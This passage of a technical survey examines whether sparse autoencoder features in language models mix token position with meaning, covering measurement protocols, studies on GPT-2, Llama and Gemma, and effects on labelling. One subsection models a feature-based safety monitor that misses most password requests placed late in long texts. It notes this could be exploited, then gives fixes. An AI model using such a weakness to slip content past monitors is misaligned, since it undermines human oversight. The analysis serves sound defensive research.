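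- **Whitespace:** On a multiple-choice test, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered the same model's accuracy from 59 to 36 per cent. Visible neutral text lowered it only to 57.5 per cent.
- **Repetition:** *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated one text 64 times and found that the activations of the same token grew further apart with each layer. It attributes this to rotary encoding, but from the second copy onwards the model can also recognise the text. Gao and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature whose strongest activations were mostly on repetitive sequences.

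Ordinary unrelated text is the best prefix, but it has an effect of its own. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that irrelevant prefixes of 1 to 300 tokens lowered the model's score for the correct answer, and that the effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens. Comparing a passage without a prefix with one that follows a long prefix would therefore mix the effect of position with the effect of having any prefix. Every offset should have a prefix of at least 50 tokens, which leaves only 14 positions if the SAE was trained on 64-token texts.

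The prefixes should also contain a full stop and a line break. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), LLaMA2-7B has outliers at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If only some prefixes contain one, the first full stop in the passage will be an outlier at some offsets and an ordinary token at others. The start marker also has to stay the same. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B's outlier at the first full stop disappeared when the researchers added a start marker.

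With several prefix texts, the researcher can separate the effect of position from that of the prefix. Each text should be longer than the largest offset, so that its last k tokens can serve as the prefix for offset k. The words just before the passage are then the same at every offset. If u and u′ are two prefix texts drawn at random, and k and k′ two offsets, we compute

D₁ = ½ E[ (f(c, k, u) − f(c, k′, u′))² ]

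D₂ = ½ E[ (f(c, k, u) − f(c, k, u′))² ]

total position effect = (D₁ − D₂) / Var(f)

D₁ measures the effect of changing both the offset and the prefix, and D₂ the effect of changing only the prefix. If D₁ is 0.34 and D₂ is 0.09 for a feature with a total variance of 1, the position effect is D₁ − D₂ = 0.25, or 25 per cent of the variance. Using a single, different text for each offset would have given about 34 per cent. The 25 per cent is a cautious estimate because the subtraction also removes any effect of position that differs between prefixes and averages out across them.

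### A protocol

1. Find out the SAE's training length and whether its training texts began with a start marker. Use the same marker, and keep all positions within that length.
2. Plot the length of the activation vectors and the reconstruction error at each position. Use the plot to list the outlier tokens, and run every later step with and without them.
3. Prepare a sample of whole documents and a sample of random windows, using only texts that fill the window.
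4. Compute the position share and position entropy of every feature on both samples, and record how often it fired.
5. Compare these scores with a baseline of rotated activations, using a threshold strict enough for the number of features.
6. Select the features with low position entropy and a random sample of the others.
7. Choose passages by their content and run them at several offsets. In GPT-2, shift the indices but keep the start token in place. In a rotary model, use several unrelated prefixes of at least 50 tokens.
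8. Compute the total position effect, subtracting the effect of the prefix where there is one.
9. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, as Delisle and Tan did with articles. Resampling single tokens would make the results look more certain than they are.

The published results should include the model, the layer, the SAE, the text length, the start marker, the number format and the rule for excluding outliers. For each feature, they should give the number of firings, the position share on both samples, the shuffled baseline and the total position effect with its range of offsets. They should also include features with null results, because readers need these to tell how common entanglement is in the dictionary.

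## What is found in deeper layers and in other models

A feature can depend on position only if the activations contain a position signal. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, that signal is the position vector that the model adds to each token. In deeper layers, and in models without position vectors, researchers have to estimate the signal. Its strength differs greatly between models.

### The strength of the position signal

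Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied the averaging behind the position share to whole activation vectors instead of single features. They split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over text c minus μ. The last part is whatever remains. The analysis excludes the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

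The relative norm measures the strength of the position part. It is the standard deviation of pos(t) along the direction in which pos(t) varies most, divided by the standard deviation of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. A value of 1 means that the activations don't vary more along any direction than pos(t) does along its main one. The table gives averages over layers for web text. BERT is an older Google model that reads text in both directions, and BLOOM is an open multilingual model.

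| Model | Position encoding | Relative norm | Dimensions of the position part | Cosine with the context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

GPT-2's relative norm drops sharply late in the model, which its average doesn't show. The norm stays between 0.97 and 1.00 up to layer 8, counting the input as layer 0, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the output. On computer code it starts falling earlier and is down to 0.81 at layer 4.

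The relative norm compares only two directions, so a value near 1 does not mean that position explains most of the variance. Suppose position has a variance of 5 along one direction and content has a variance of 1 along each of 100 others. The relative norm is 1, but position explains only 5/105, or 4.8 per cent, of the total variance.

We estimate that position accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, excluding the first position. This estimate multiplies figures from two studies. Delisle and Tan found that the leading direction accounts for 3.9 per cent of the variance once the first position is excluded. By Song and Zhong's figures, position accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance along that direction, and the whole position part has about 1.9 times the variance of its leading direction. The two studies used texts of different lengths, so the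 true figure could be well above or below our estimate.

The Llama 2 figure of 0.14 needs more caution because much of it may reflect an outlier token instead of a gradual position code. After the input layer, nearly all the variance in Llama 2's position part lies along a single direction, and on web text the relative norm hardly changes from layer to layer. Outlier tokens would produce this pattern. Llama 2 has one at the first full stop or line break, which usually comes early in a text, and excluding the first token doesn't remove it.

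These figures also contain some noise. Song and Zhong measured relative norms of 0.03 to 0.04 at the input of a rotary model, even though it has no position signal there. On Wikipedia text, the values for most of Llama 2's deeper layers were only 0.06 to 0.08.

### What orthogonal averages leave open

In GPT-2, the position and context parts are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity is 0.05, and Song and Zhong give about 0.1 as the value for random vectors. Their paper describes the figure as an average in one place and a maximum in another. In Llama 2 and BLOOM, the similarity is above the random value, so the two parts are less cleanly separated.

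Near-orthogonality means that an SAE could keep position and topic apart. In a deeper layer, the input to feature i before the ReLU is

wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · pos(t) + wᵢ · ctx(c) + wᵢ · resid(c, t) − θᵢ

If the encoder weights wᵢ are orthogonal to the position dimensions, the second term is zero at every position. GPT-2's position part spans about 11 of 768 dimensions, so a feature's encoder weights could be orthogonal to it and still use almost all of the space.

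The second term also gives a quick check in any layer. A researcher can compute wᵢ · pos(t) for every feature and position, then compare each feature's range with the strengths at which it fires. Features whose range is large relative to those strengths are worth testing with moved passages. Even a small cosine between the encoder weights and the position vector can matter if the position vector is long. With encoder weights of length 1, a cosine of 0.05 with a position vector of length 40 changes the feature's input by 2.

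A small range does not clear the feature, because position and content can also interact in the residual. Suppose an activation has three entries:

1. The first is −1 in the first half of a text and 1 in the second half.
2. The second is −1 in texts about geography and 1 in texts about law.
3. The third is the product of the other two.

The position averages vary only in the first entry and the context averages only in the second, so the two parts are exactly orthogonal. But a feature that responds to the third entry fires in the second half of legal texts and the first half of geographical ones. Its position and topic shares are both 0, and its interaction share is 100 per cent. The dictionary can also add interactions, since a threshold can combine two orthogonal directions into one feature, as the "river" example showed.

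Song and Zhong's context part is also a rather coarse measure of content, because it is an average over a whole text. In their plots, these averages cluster by document. Information about individual words goes into the residual, so a word's direction could overlap with position even if topic directions don't. Song and Zhong say the residual is not negligible and leave its interactions to future work. Their averages could not isolate those interactions, because each text appeared at only one set of positions.

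Song and Zhong found some separation between position and content in GPT-2's attention weights. In many heads, apart from a component that treats each dimension separately, the large weights are concentrated in about 20 leading position directions. In an idealised head of this kind, a query's match with a key is the sum of a position term and a content term, with no cross terms. Features for queries and keys could then separate position from content cleanly, but Song and Zhong present this as a heuristic.

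A model can also be built to keep position and meaning apart. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes an encoder that processes them in separate streams. Two dimensions captured 94 per cent of the variance in its position stream, and its attention heads specialised almost entirely in either structure or meaning. This is evidence that a model can work with position and meaning separated, but GPT-2 is not constrained to separate them.

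### How the signal forms without position vectors

Dong, Li and colleagues used the same kind of averaging in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) to trace position through the layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. They trained it further in several versions, including one with rotary encoding and one with no position encoding. After the first layer, only the first four or so tokens had distinctive position averages. By layer 7, the averages were spread out across all positions.

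An SAE trained after the first layer of such a model therefore mainly has to represent the start of the text. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows a similar pattern in Llama, where early positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. GPT-2's positions instead form a helix.

Dong and colleagues suspected that later tokens get their position information from the first four. To test this, they deleted parts of those four tokens' vectors inside attention and compared the resulting position averages for tokens after the 256th with the originals. In the version without position encoding, deleting the position part reduced the cosine similarity to −0.18, while deleting the content part left it above 0.99.

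The result for the rotary version is harder to interpret. Deleting the whole position vector, including μ, reduced the similarity only to 0.85. Deleting just the deviation from μ reduced it to 0.17, although this should remove less information. The second deletion also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from about 6 to over 1,000, so the model was barely working.

Absolute position has a mostly small effect on individual attention heads in rotary models. Ruscio and colleagues found that it explained at most an additional 5 per cent of the variance in attention scores in any head in Llama, 11 per cent in Qwen and 24 per cent in Mistral. The average in Llama was 1.2 per cent on natural text and almost the same on random tokens. The leak therefore occurs even without meaningful text, which suggests that it is largely additive, although interactions could cancel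 out in the averages.

### Oscillating averages in GPT-2

Seonglae Cho studied SAE features, whereas Song and Zhong, Dong, and Ruscio studied the model's own activations or attention scores. For the 2025 post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Cho trained TopK SAEs on all twelve layers of GPT-2 small and plotted the activation at each position, averaged over all features. The average rose and fell about twice over the length of the text in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3.

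GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, which would produce such waves. Cho tested this by setting the vectors to zero and, separately, by shuffling them among the 1,024 positions. The pattern vanished both times. This is good evidence that the position vectors cause the pattern, though both changes also worsened the model's predictions and the SAEs' reconstructions.

Cho's standard training passages were 128 tokens long, but the plots seem to cover far more positions. Chughtai and Lau found that features of a first-layer SAE trained on 128-token passages fire wrongly beyond that length. The same errors could contribute to the waves in Cho's plots. Cho lists the shorter training passages as a limitation.

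The average over all features doesn't show which of them follow position. If 16 features fire on each token and their combined strength is 8 higher at the top of the wave than at the bottom, a single positional feature could account for the whole difference while the other 15 stay the same. Or 16 word features could each vary by 0.5, and all of them would depend on position.

Even then, the dependence might be too weak to matter. If each word feature has an average strength of 5 when it fires, a sine wave that varies by 0.5 from trough to peak has a standard deviation of 0.18, or 3.5 per cent of the average. By the approximation for rare features, each feature's total position effect would be only about 0.1 per cent. Someone could settle this with Cho's SAEs by plotting each feature's average strength against position, using only the tokens on which that feature fires.

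The doubled frequency in layers 1 to 3 has no established explanation. Cho noticed that, in the early layers of a different set of SAEs, features fell into one group with high activations and another with low activations. Cho hypothesizes that position features are active mainly in the early layers, which creates two sets of features in different subspaces, and that the two sets together double the frequency. Cho calls this speculative and says that features for single tokens could explain the two groups instead.

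A simpler possibility is that one feature fires on the upper half of a wave and another fires on the lower half, so their sum peaks twice in every cycle. An SAE can easily produce such a pair because its activations can't be negative.

Cho also suggests that position features disappear quickly after the early layers, since the dictionaries of neighbouring early layers have few features in common. But position itself remains in the residual stream. Song and Zhong found it to be about as strong as any other direction up to layer 8, and Cho's plots oscillate in the later layers too. Perhaps the later dictionaries represent position with different or fewer features.

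### Frequently firing features in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues examined individual features, but only "dense" ones, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They computed the rank correlations described earlier over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

Of the three families of features the researchers found, those that track the start of the input appear throughout the model, while those that track paragraphs or sentences are prominent only before layer 10. The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.4 because it separates visible groups of outliers from the other dense features.

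The test with added line breaks suggested that paragraph features follow real paragraphs, but it covered only one feature in layer 5. The paragraph and sentence families also overlap, because line breaks often follow full stops. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these features combine two of the model's underlying signals.

The correlations don't rule out entanglement. A correlation of 0.4 means that a straight line through the ranks explains 16 per cent of their variance. The other 84 per cent could come from content, interactions between content and position, or position effects that rise and fall. For example, one sentence feature in layer 5 fires at the beginnings of sentences but also activates strongly on topic sentences, so it may respond partly to a sentence's role in its paragraph. Comparing its activation on the same sentence at the start and in the middle of a paragraph would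 help test this.

Dense features usually come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so an SAE can use two features for one signal. A count of positional features may therefore be about twice the number of position signals. The signals appear to come from the model rather than from SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense features from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features.

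The survey covered only dense features. At layer 25, a group of 21 features made up 20 per cent of the dense ones, which implies about 105 dense features in a dictionary of about 16,000. The search therefore left out more than 99 per cent of the features, including all those that respond to rare words. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features.

Sun and colleagues also describe "context-binding" features, whose meaning seems to change from one text to the next. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers tested the pair by pushing the model's activations along each feature's direction and having another language model judge which feature the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4 per cent of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and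 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts.

Context-binding features could produce false positives in a test for position. Putting unrelated text in front of a passage adds a new topic, which could change what these features respond to in the passage, and a researcher might mistake that change for an effect of position. Using several prefixes at each offset, as in the earlier protocol, helps guard against this.

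### Features that count characters in a line

In some tasks, a feature should represent position. For example, to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model must estimate how many characters the current line already contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took prose without line breaks and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features, a relative of the SAE whose features can span several layers. To find features that track character count, they averaged each feature's activation at every count and looked for large differences between the averages. The variance of these averages is the numerator of the position share when position is measured by character count.

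Ten features stood out, each firing over its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give a finer estimate of the count than either alone. The model's average activations for the 150 possible counts form a curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features divide this curve into overlapping stretches and reconstruct it well.

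Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve:

- **Removal:** When the researchers deleted the subspace containing the curve, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere.
- **Replacement:** In a prompt where the current line had 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

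A high position share is not a flaw in these features. A label such as "35 to 55 characters into the line" describes a position, so the label would be wrong if the share were low.

Later in the model, "break predictor" features combine position with content. They fire only if the next word is too long for the space that remains. Suppose that the remaining space and the length of the next word each range from 1 to 15 characters, that all combinations are equally likely, and that a feature has strength 1 when the word doesn't fit and 0 otherwise. The shares are easy to compute:

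1. The word is too long in 105 of the 225 combinations, so the feature's variance is (105/225) × (120/225) = 0.249.
2. If i characters remain, the feature's average is (15 − i)/15. These averages have a variance of 0.083, so position explains a third of the total.
3. By symmetry, word length explains another third.
4. There is no residual, so the interaction explains the last third.

The total position effect is 67 per cent. By the definition used so far, this feature is entangled, because the effect of changing the word's length depends on position. But the label "the next word does not fit" describes it fully. A large interaction share therefore shows that a label has to mention both position and content, and is a problem only if the label omits one of them.

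An appendix to the study reports a less expected interaction, between character position and line width. Three features all fire roughly 20 to 45 characters into a line, but one fires at every width, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more on lines that are about to end. A label giving only the character range would be incomplete for the second and third. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. They do not measure how much of each feature's variance depends on line width, or whether the wording of the text also matters.

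They also report that the features were hard to understand at first. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages on which each fired most strongly did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text wrapped at known widths.

### Line position in open models

In 2026, researchers at T-Tech looked for the same features in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count. The table gives some of the results. The accuracy range for GPT-2 covers its sizes from small to XL.

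| Model | Line-break accuracy | Best layer for the probe | Variance in the count that the probe explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 85% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 72% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 36% |

GPT-2 is by far the weakest, although it has the strongest signal for absolute position in Song and Zhong's comparison. Size does not explain the gap, since Pythia-410M is much smaller than GPT-2 XL. The researchers suspect the training data is responsible. Surveying a newer model only for absolute position would therefore miss a signal that the model represents well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a probe after layer 1 already explained 98.5 per cent of the variance, but in the open models the best layer was never one of the first two.

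The researchers averaged each SAE feature's activation at every character count and ranked the features by the variance of these averages. The top 20 features in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 had peaks spread over almost the whole line. One Llama feature peaked at about 62 characters and one Gemma feature at about 69. In Llama and Gemma, projecting the activations onto the directions of these features preserved most of the curve. In GPT-2, the projected curve matched the original less closely, and more of the features peaked near the ends of the line.

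This ranking favours strong features because it does not divide by each feature's total variance. If one feature fires ten times as strongly as another but otherwise behaves identically, its score is a hundred times higher, although their position shares are equal. Like the peak score, the ranking puts features for rare words near the bottom. The method therefore finds the main counting features, but it can't show how many other features also depend on line position.

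Because every line is 150 characters wide, the open-model test also cannot distinguish a feature that counts from the start of the line from one that counts down to the end. A token 62 characters into the line, for example, always has 88 characters left. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width. Repeating the open-model test at several widths would separate the two kinds of counting and show whether the open models also have features that respond to both character count and line width.

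## When mixed features make an interpretation wrong

A mixed feature causes errors only when someone relies on an interpretation that leaves out position. If a feature labelled "river" responds to "river" only early in the text, the label is wrong for most of a long document. A monitor that uses the feature, or an experiment that switches it off, will also give different results at different positions.

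### Labels and short excerpts

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system for labelling features. They ran the models on windows of 256 tokens, then gave a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which a feature had fired, and it wrote a description of the feature. In one of their tests, another model used the description to decide which of a new set of excerpts activated the feature. The excerpts don't show where in the window each token was, so the first model is unlikely to write a description such as "river, early in the text".

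Suppose an SAE was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and one of its features fires on every "river" in the first 256 positions but on only one in five after that. The label "the word *river*" is perfect in windows of 256 tokens, but in full texts the feature fires on only 40 per cent of the occurrences (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20).

Longer windows alone would not expose the error. Suppose the scoring model judges 100 excerpts where the feature fired and 100 random ones where it did not. If "river" is one token in 10,000, about 0.3 per cent of random 32-token excerpts contain it. On average, only 0.2 of the 100 excerpts where the feature did not fire would contain a "river" that it missed, so the label would still score almost 100 per cent. To find the error, a researcher has to search for "river" late in the text and check whether the feature fires there.

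Paulo and colleagues found signs that window length matters. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features never fired in 256-token windows, compared with 5 per cent at the SAE's training length of 1,024 tokens. The choice of text also mattered, since only 1 per cent never fired in short windows of text closer to the training data. Excerpt length did not significantly change the scores, but longer excerpts still would not include each token's index. Paulo and colleagues expect their system to poorly describe features that depend on long contexts, and leave those features to future work.

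Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked directly for missed cases. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature had fired, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent for the real examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

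About 6 per cent of these well-labelled features therefore miss at least half of their cases, but it is unclear how much position contributes. The researchers cut each excerpt to ten tokens on either side of the activating one, which moves that token to about the eleventh position and removes most of its context. They then excluded features that fired on less than 90 per cent of their shortened excerpts or were too rare to supply 15 excerpts. These two rules removed 79 per cent of the 10,000 sampled features, probably including many that depend on position. Adding unrelated text before a shortened excerpt to return the token to its original position would help separate the effects of position and lost context. The feature should fire again if it depends on a late position, but not if it depends on the missing context.

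### Comparison with feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails on cases that a more specific feature covers, as in the earlier example of a feature for tokens starting with S that did not fire on "short". To trace the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, to recognise words starting with S. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information.

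The model used that information. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

If a joint feature fired for "river" at positions 10 to 20, the ordinary "river" feature could fail to fire there. This gap would be harder to notice than a "starts with S" feature failing to fire on "short". Someone checking a list of words starting with S will eventually come to "short", but they can't find a gap that depends on position by checking a list of words.

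Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure starts with tokens that a probe classifies correctly but the main features miss. It counts a case as absorption only if a single other feature, pointing partly along the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Researchers could apply this measure to position by training a probe for a word and grouping the misses by token position. This would underestimate absorption because the measure ignores cases where the main features only weaken or where several other features share the absorption.

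### A monitor with a position-dependent miss rate

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes features unreliable as classifiers, especially where missing a case is serious. Position can cause the same problem, even when its interaction with meaning is small.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a feature for password requests exceeds a strength of 6. On genuine requests, the feature's average strength is 8 in the first quarter of the text and falls by 1 in each later quarter. The wording of the request also changes the strength, with a standard deviation of 1 around these averages. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the miss rates are:

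| Part of the text | Average strength | Requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 8 | 2% |
| Second quarter | 7 | 16% |
| Third quarter | 6 | 50% |
| Fourth quarter | 5 | 84% |

A developer who tests the monitor only on short prompts would measure a miss rate of 2 per cent, but the rate over the whole text is 38 per cent. Anyone who knew about this weakness could put a request at the end of a long document to try to get it past the monitor.

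The variance scores would barely reflect this problem. The four averages have a variance of 1.25, and the average squared strength on requests is 44.5. Since requests are rare, the total position effect is about 1.25/44.5, or 2.8 per cent, and nearly all of it is interaction. The miss rate varies so much because the threshold lies in the middle of the strengths, where a small shift moves many requests across it.

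Lowering the threshold to 3 would reduce the miss rate to 2 per cent in the last quarter and almost zero elsewhere. It would also cause more false alarms, depending on how strongly the feature fires on harmless text. The developer could instead lower the threshold by 1 from each quarter to the next, which would keep the miss rate at 2 per cent throughout and add false alarms only after the first quarter. The developer could also raise the alarm if any of several tokens in the request passes the threshold. With ten independent tokens, the miss rate in the last quarter would fall from 84 to 18 per cent, but tokens in the same request are unlikely to be independent.

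### Where researchers measure a feature's effect

To test whether a feature matters to the model, researchers often ablate it (subtract its contribution from the activation) and measure how much the next-token predictions change. A feature fires on many tokens, and researchers usually ablate it on the token where it fires most strongly. For an entangled feature, that token will tend to lie in the range of positions where the feature responds best, so the result may not apply at other positions.

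Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that the choice of token also depends heavily on the dictionary. Noël compared six of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Google released for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, matching features between each pair by the similarity of their directions. Depending on the pair, the two dictionaries gave the same token for only 30 to 48 per cent of the matched features. Even among features with nearly identical directions, agreement reached only 60 per cent.

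A feature's importance may seem to differ between two SAEs only because the researcher tested it on different tokens. To measure this, Noël trained six SAEs for each of two models. Each set of six started from the same weights and differed in one training choice, so that a given entry could stand for the same feature in each SAE. The table gives the share of variance in the measured effects that comes from differences between the SAEs on particular features. Two rules for choosing the shared tokens gave somewhat different results.

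| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens, main rule | Shared tokens, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when features are compared on the same token, although about half of it remains in the smaller model under the alternative rule. An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but Noël withdrew that claim after this comparison. The comparison covers only features that fired on a common token in all six SAEs, which were trained far less than Google's.

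None of this shows that the features are entangled. Noël's "position" is the particular token in a particular text where the measurement is taken, so changing it also changes the word and its context. A feature that doesn't depend on the token's index could still have a large effect in one sentence and a small one in another.

Noël's other results provide little evidence that the index matters. In one analysis, 67.4 per cent of the variance in measured effects lay between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. The token's relative position, the feature's strength there and the rank of that strength together explained only 0.5 per cent of this variance. Such a regression could miss effects that rise and fall repeatedly with position or occur only in a narrow range of positions, but it does not support the idea that effects steadily grow or shrink through the text.

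A causal test for entanglement should place the same passage at several offsets and ablate the feature at the same token each time. It should also divide the effect by the size of the change, because ablating a feature that fires three times as strongly removes three times as much. This correction can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained dictionary with equally rare ones from a random dictionary. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones before the correction and 1.69 times after it.

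Ablating the feature at an offset where it does not fire has no effect. The model may still use the word at that position, because another feature can carry the information, as the "short" feature did.

### Supposed reasoning features

Position is only one of the simple properties that can be mislabeled as meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined features that seemed to respond to reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text.

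The researchers then inserted some of each feature's strongest tokens, typically three, into text without any reasoning. If a feature detects reasoning, a few extra words should hardly affect it. Yet 45 to 90 per cent of the features in each combination became more active, counting small increases. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent of features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

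The researchers tested 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. For each feature, they had a language model write text that contained no reasoning but would activate the feature, and paraphrase reasoning so that the feature no longer fired. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The test was strict enough that a feature that usually tracks reasoning could fail it. The study also does not rule out features that mix stock phrases with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning information spread over many features. But it shows how a label can be wrong when two properties occur together. Stock phrases are common in written reasoning, just as names are common at the start of documents, and strongly activating examples alone aren't enough to determine which of the two properties a feature responds to. Inserting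 tokens changes the suspected trigger while leaving most of the text unchanged, and moving a passage changes its position in the same controlled way.

Many of the supposed reasoning features would need a new label, but the label of an entangled feature is usually just incomplete. For example, a complete label for the "river" feature would still include the word "river".

### Names and name order in GPT-2 small

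Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) provide more direct evidence about mixing in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The correct answer depends on both names and which one is repeated. The model's attention heads also use the order of the names, which the paper calls position.

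The researchers built two dictionaries by hand from average activations. The first added a vector for the name to a separate vector for the order. The second had one vector for every combination of name and order, so it could also represent interactions between them. The first reproduced between 91 and 100 per cent of the variance in the second's output, depending on the type of head and activation. In these heads, the model itself seems to combine name and order almost entirely by addition.

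SAEs trained on web text nevertheless learned features that mix name and position. In the keys of the heads that copy the missing name, Makelov and colleagues found some features for the first or second position and others for a particular name in a particular position. In those same keys, separate vectors for name and position had explained essentially all of the variance explained by using one vector for each combination of the two. This supports the earlier argument that an SAE can create a joint feature even where the model only adds a name vector and a position vector.

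The evidence comes from a few sentence templates, and the names always occupied the same token positions. A feature for "the first name" might therefore respond to the order of the names or to their absolute token positions, and these prompts can't show which.

Mixing also affects edits made with SAE features. Makelov and colleagues tried to change a name or the order of the names by removing one active feature and adding another. They point out that an SAE with one feature for each complete combination of names and order would reproduce every prompt perfectly but offer no separate control over a name, because changing one name would mean replacing the entire representation. They therefore measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. TopK SAEs trained on these sentences came close to the hand-built vectors. SAEs with the older L1 design did much worse, and L1 SAEs trained on web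 text did worse still.

### Arguments in defence of mixed features

A mixed feature may describe the model accurately. The line-break features in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine position with word length because the task requires it. Researchers can check for this using the comparison from Makelov and colleagues. They average the model's activations for each combination of word and position, then test whether these averages explain clearly more variance than the sum of separate averages for word and position. If they don't, the mixing probably comes from the dictionary.

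Several mixed features can also work together to represent a word independently of its position. Suppose one feature fires on "river" outside positions 10 to 20 and a joint feature fires on it inside that range. An alarm that responds to either one catches every "river". The two features can also contribute equally along the word direction. In the earlier example, the joint feature fired at 1.41 and its direction lay midway between the word and window directions, so it contributed 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1 along the word direction, the same as the ordinary feature.

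Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in Gemma 2 2B, with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital. A classifier using both recognised the letter much better than one using either alone. Finding all the features that belong together is difficult. Makelov and colleagues saw SAEs split information about the order of two names across ten or more features, which had no clear meaning and were each active on a small set of sentences. For detection alone, a linear probe may be simpler, since no SAE in Chanin and colleagues' tests matched the probes at recognising first letters. A probe can depend on position too, so it needs the same tests.

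A small interaction between position and meaning may not matter. The password feature fired on nearly every request at every position, so its label was correct. It failed only when used as a monitor with a threshold of 6.

### A rule for judging claims

For a feature that responds to a rare class of tokens, the interaction share limits how often the feature can be silent. Let w be the fraction of positions at which it fires on those tokens. If it responds to all of them alike, its average squared strength on them is at least the squared average divided by w. It follows that

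fraction of positions at which the feature is silent = 1 − w ≤ interaction share

If a feature's interaction share is 5 per cent, it can fail to activate on its class at no more than 5 per cent of positions. If it responds to some tokens more strongly than others, this limit applies to an average weighted towards the strongest responses. The share should be measured by moving passages to different positions, because using the token as a stand-in for meaning can make it too low.

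The share also indicates how much the strength varies across positions. By the earlier approximation, when the share is 5 per cent, the standard deviation is 23 per cent of the average strength.

Different claims therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | When it survives |
|---|---|
| "The feature fires on X" | The interaction share is below the miss rate that the user can accept. Otherwise, the label needs a range of positions. |
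| "The feature's strength measures X" | The variation in strength that the share implies is small compared with the differences the user wants to measure. |
| "The monitor catches X" | The measured miss rate is acceptable in the worst range of positions. A low share is not enough. |
| "Removing the feature has this effect" | It holds for the tokens tested, whatever the share. Extending it to other positions requires repeating the test there. |
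| "The model represents X at every position" | A high share does not refute it, because other features may carry X where this one is silent. It needs a test of several features together or of the activations themselves. |
| "The model combines X with position" | A high share does not establish it, because the SAE may have created the interaction. Joint averages of the model's activations have to reproduce more variance than separate ones. |

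## Training dictionaries that keep position apart

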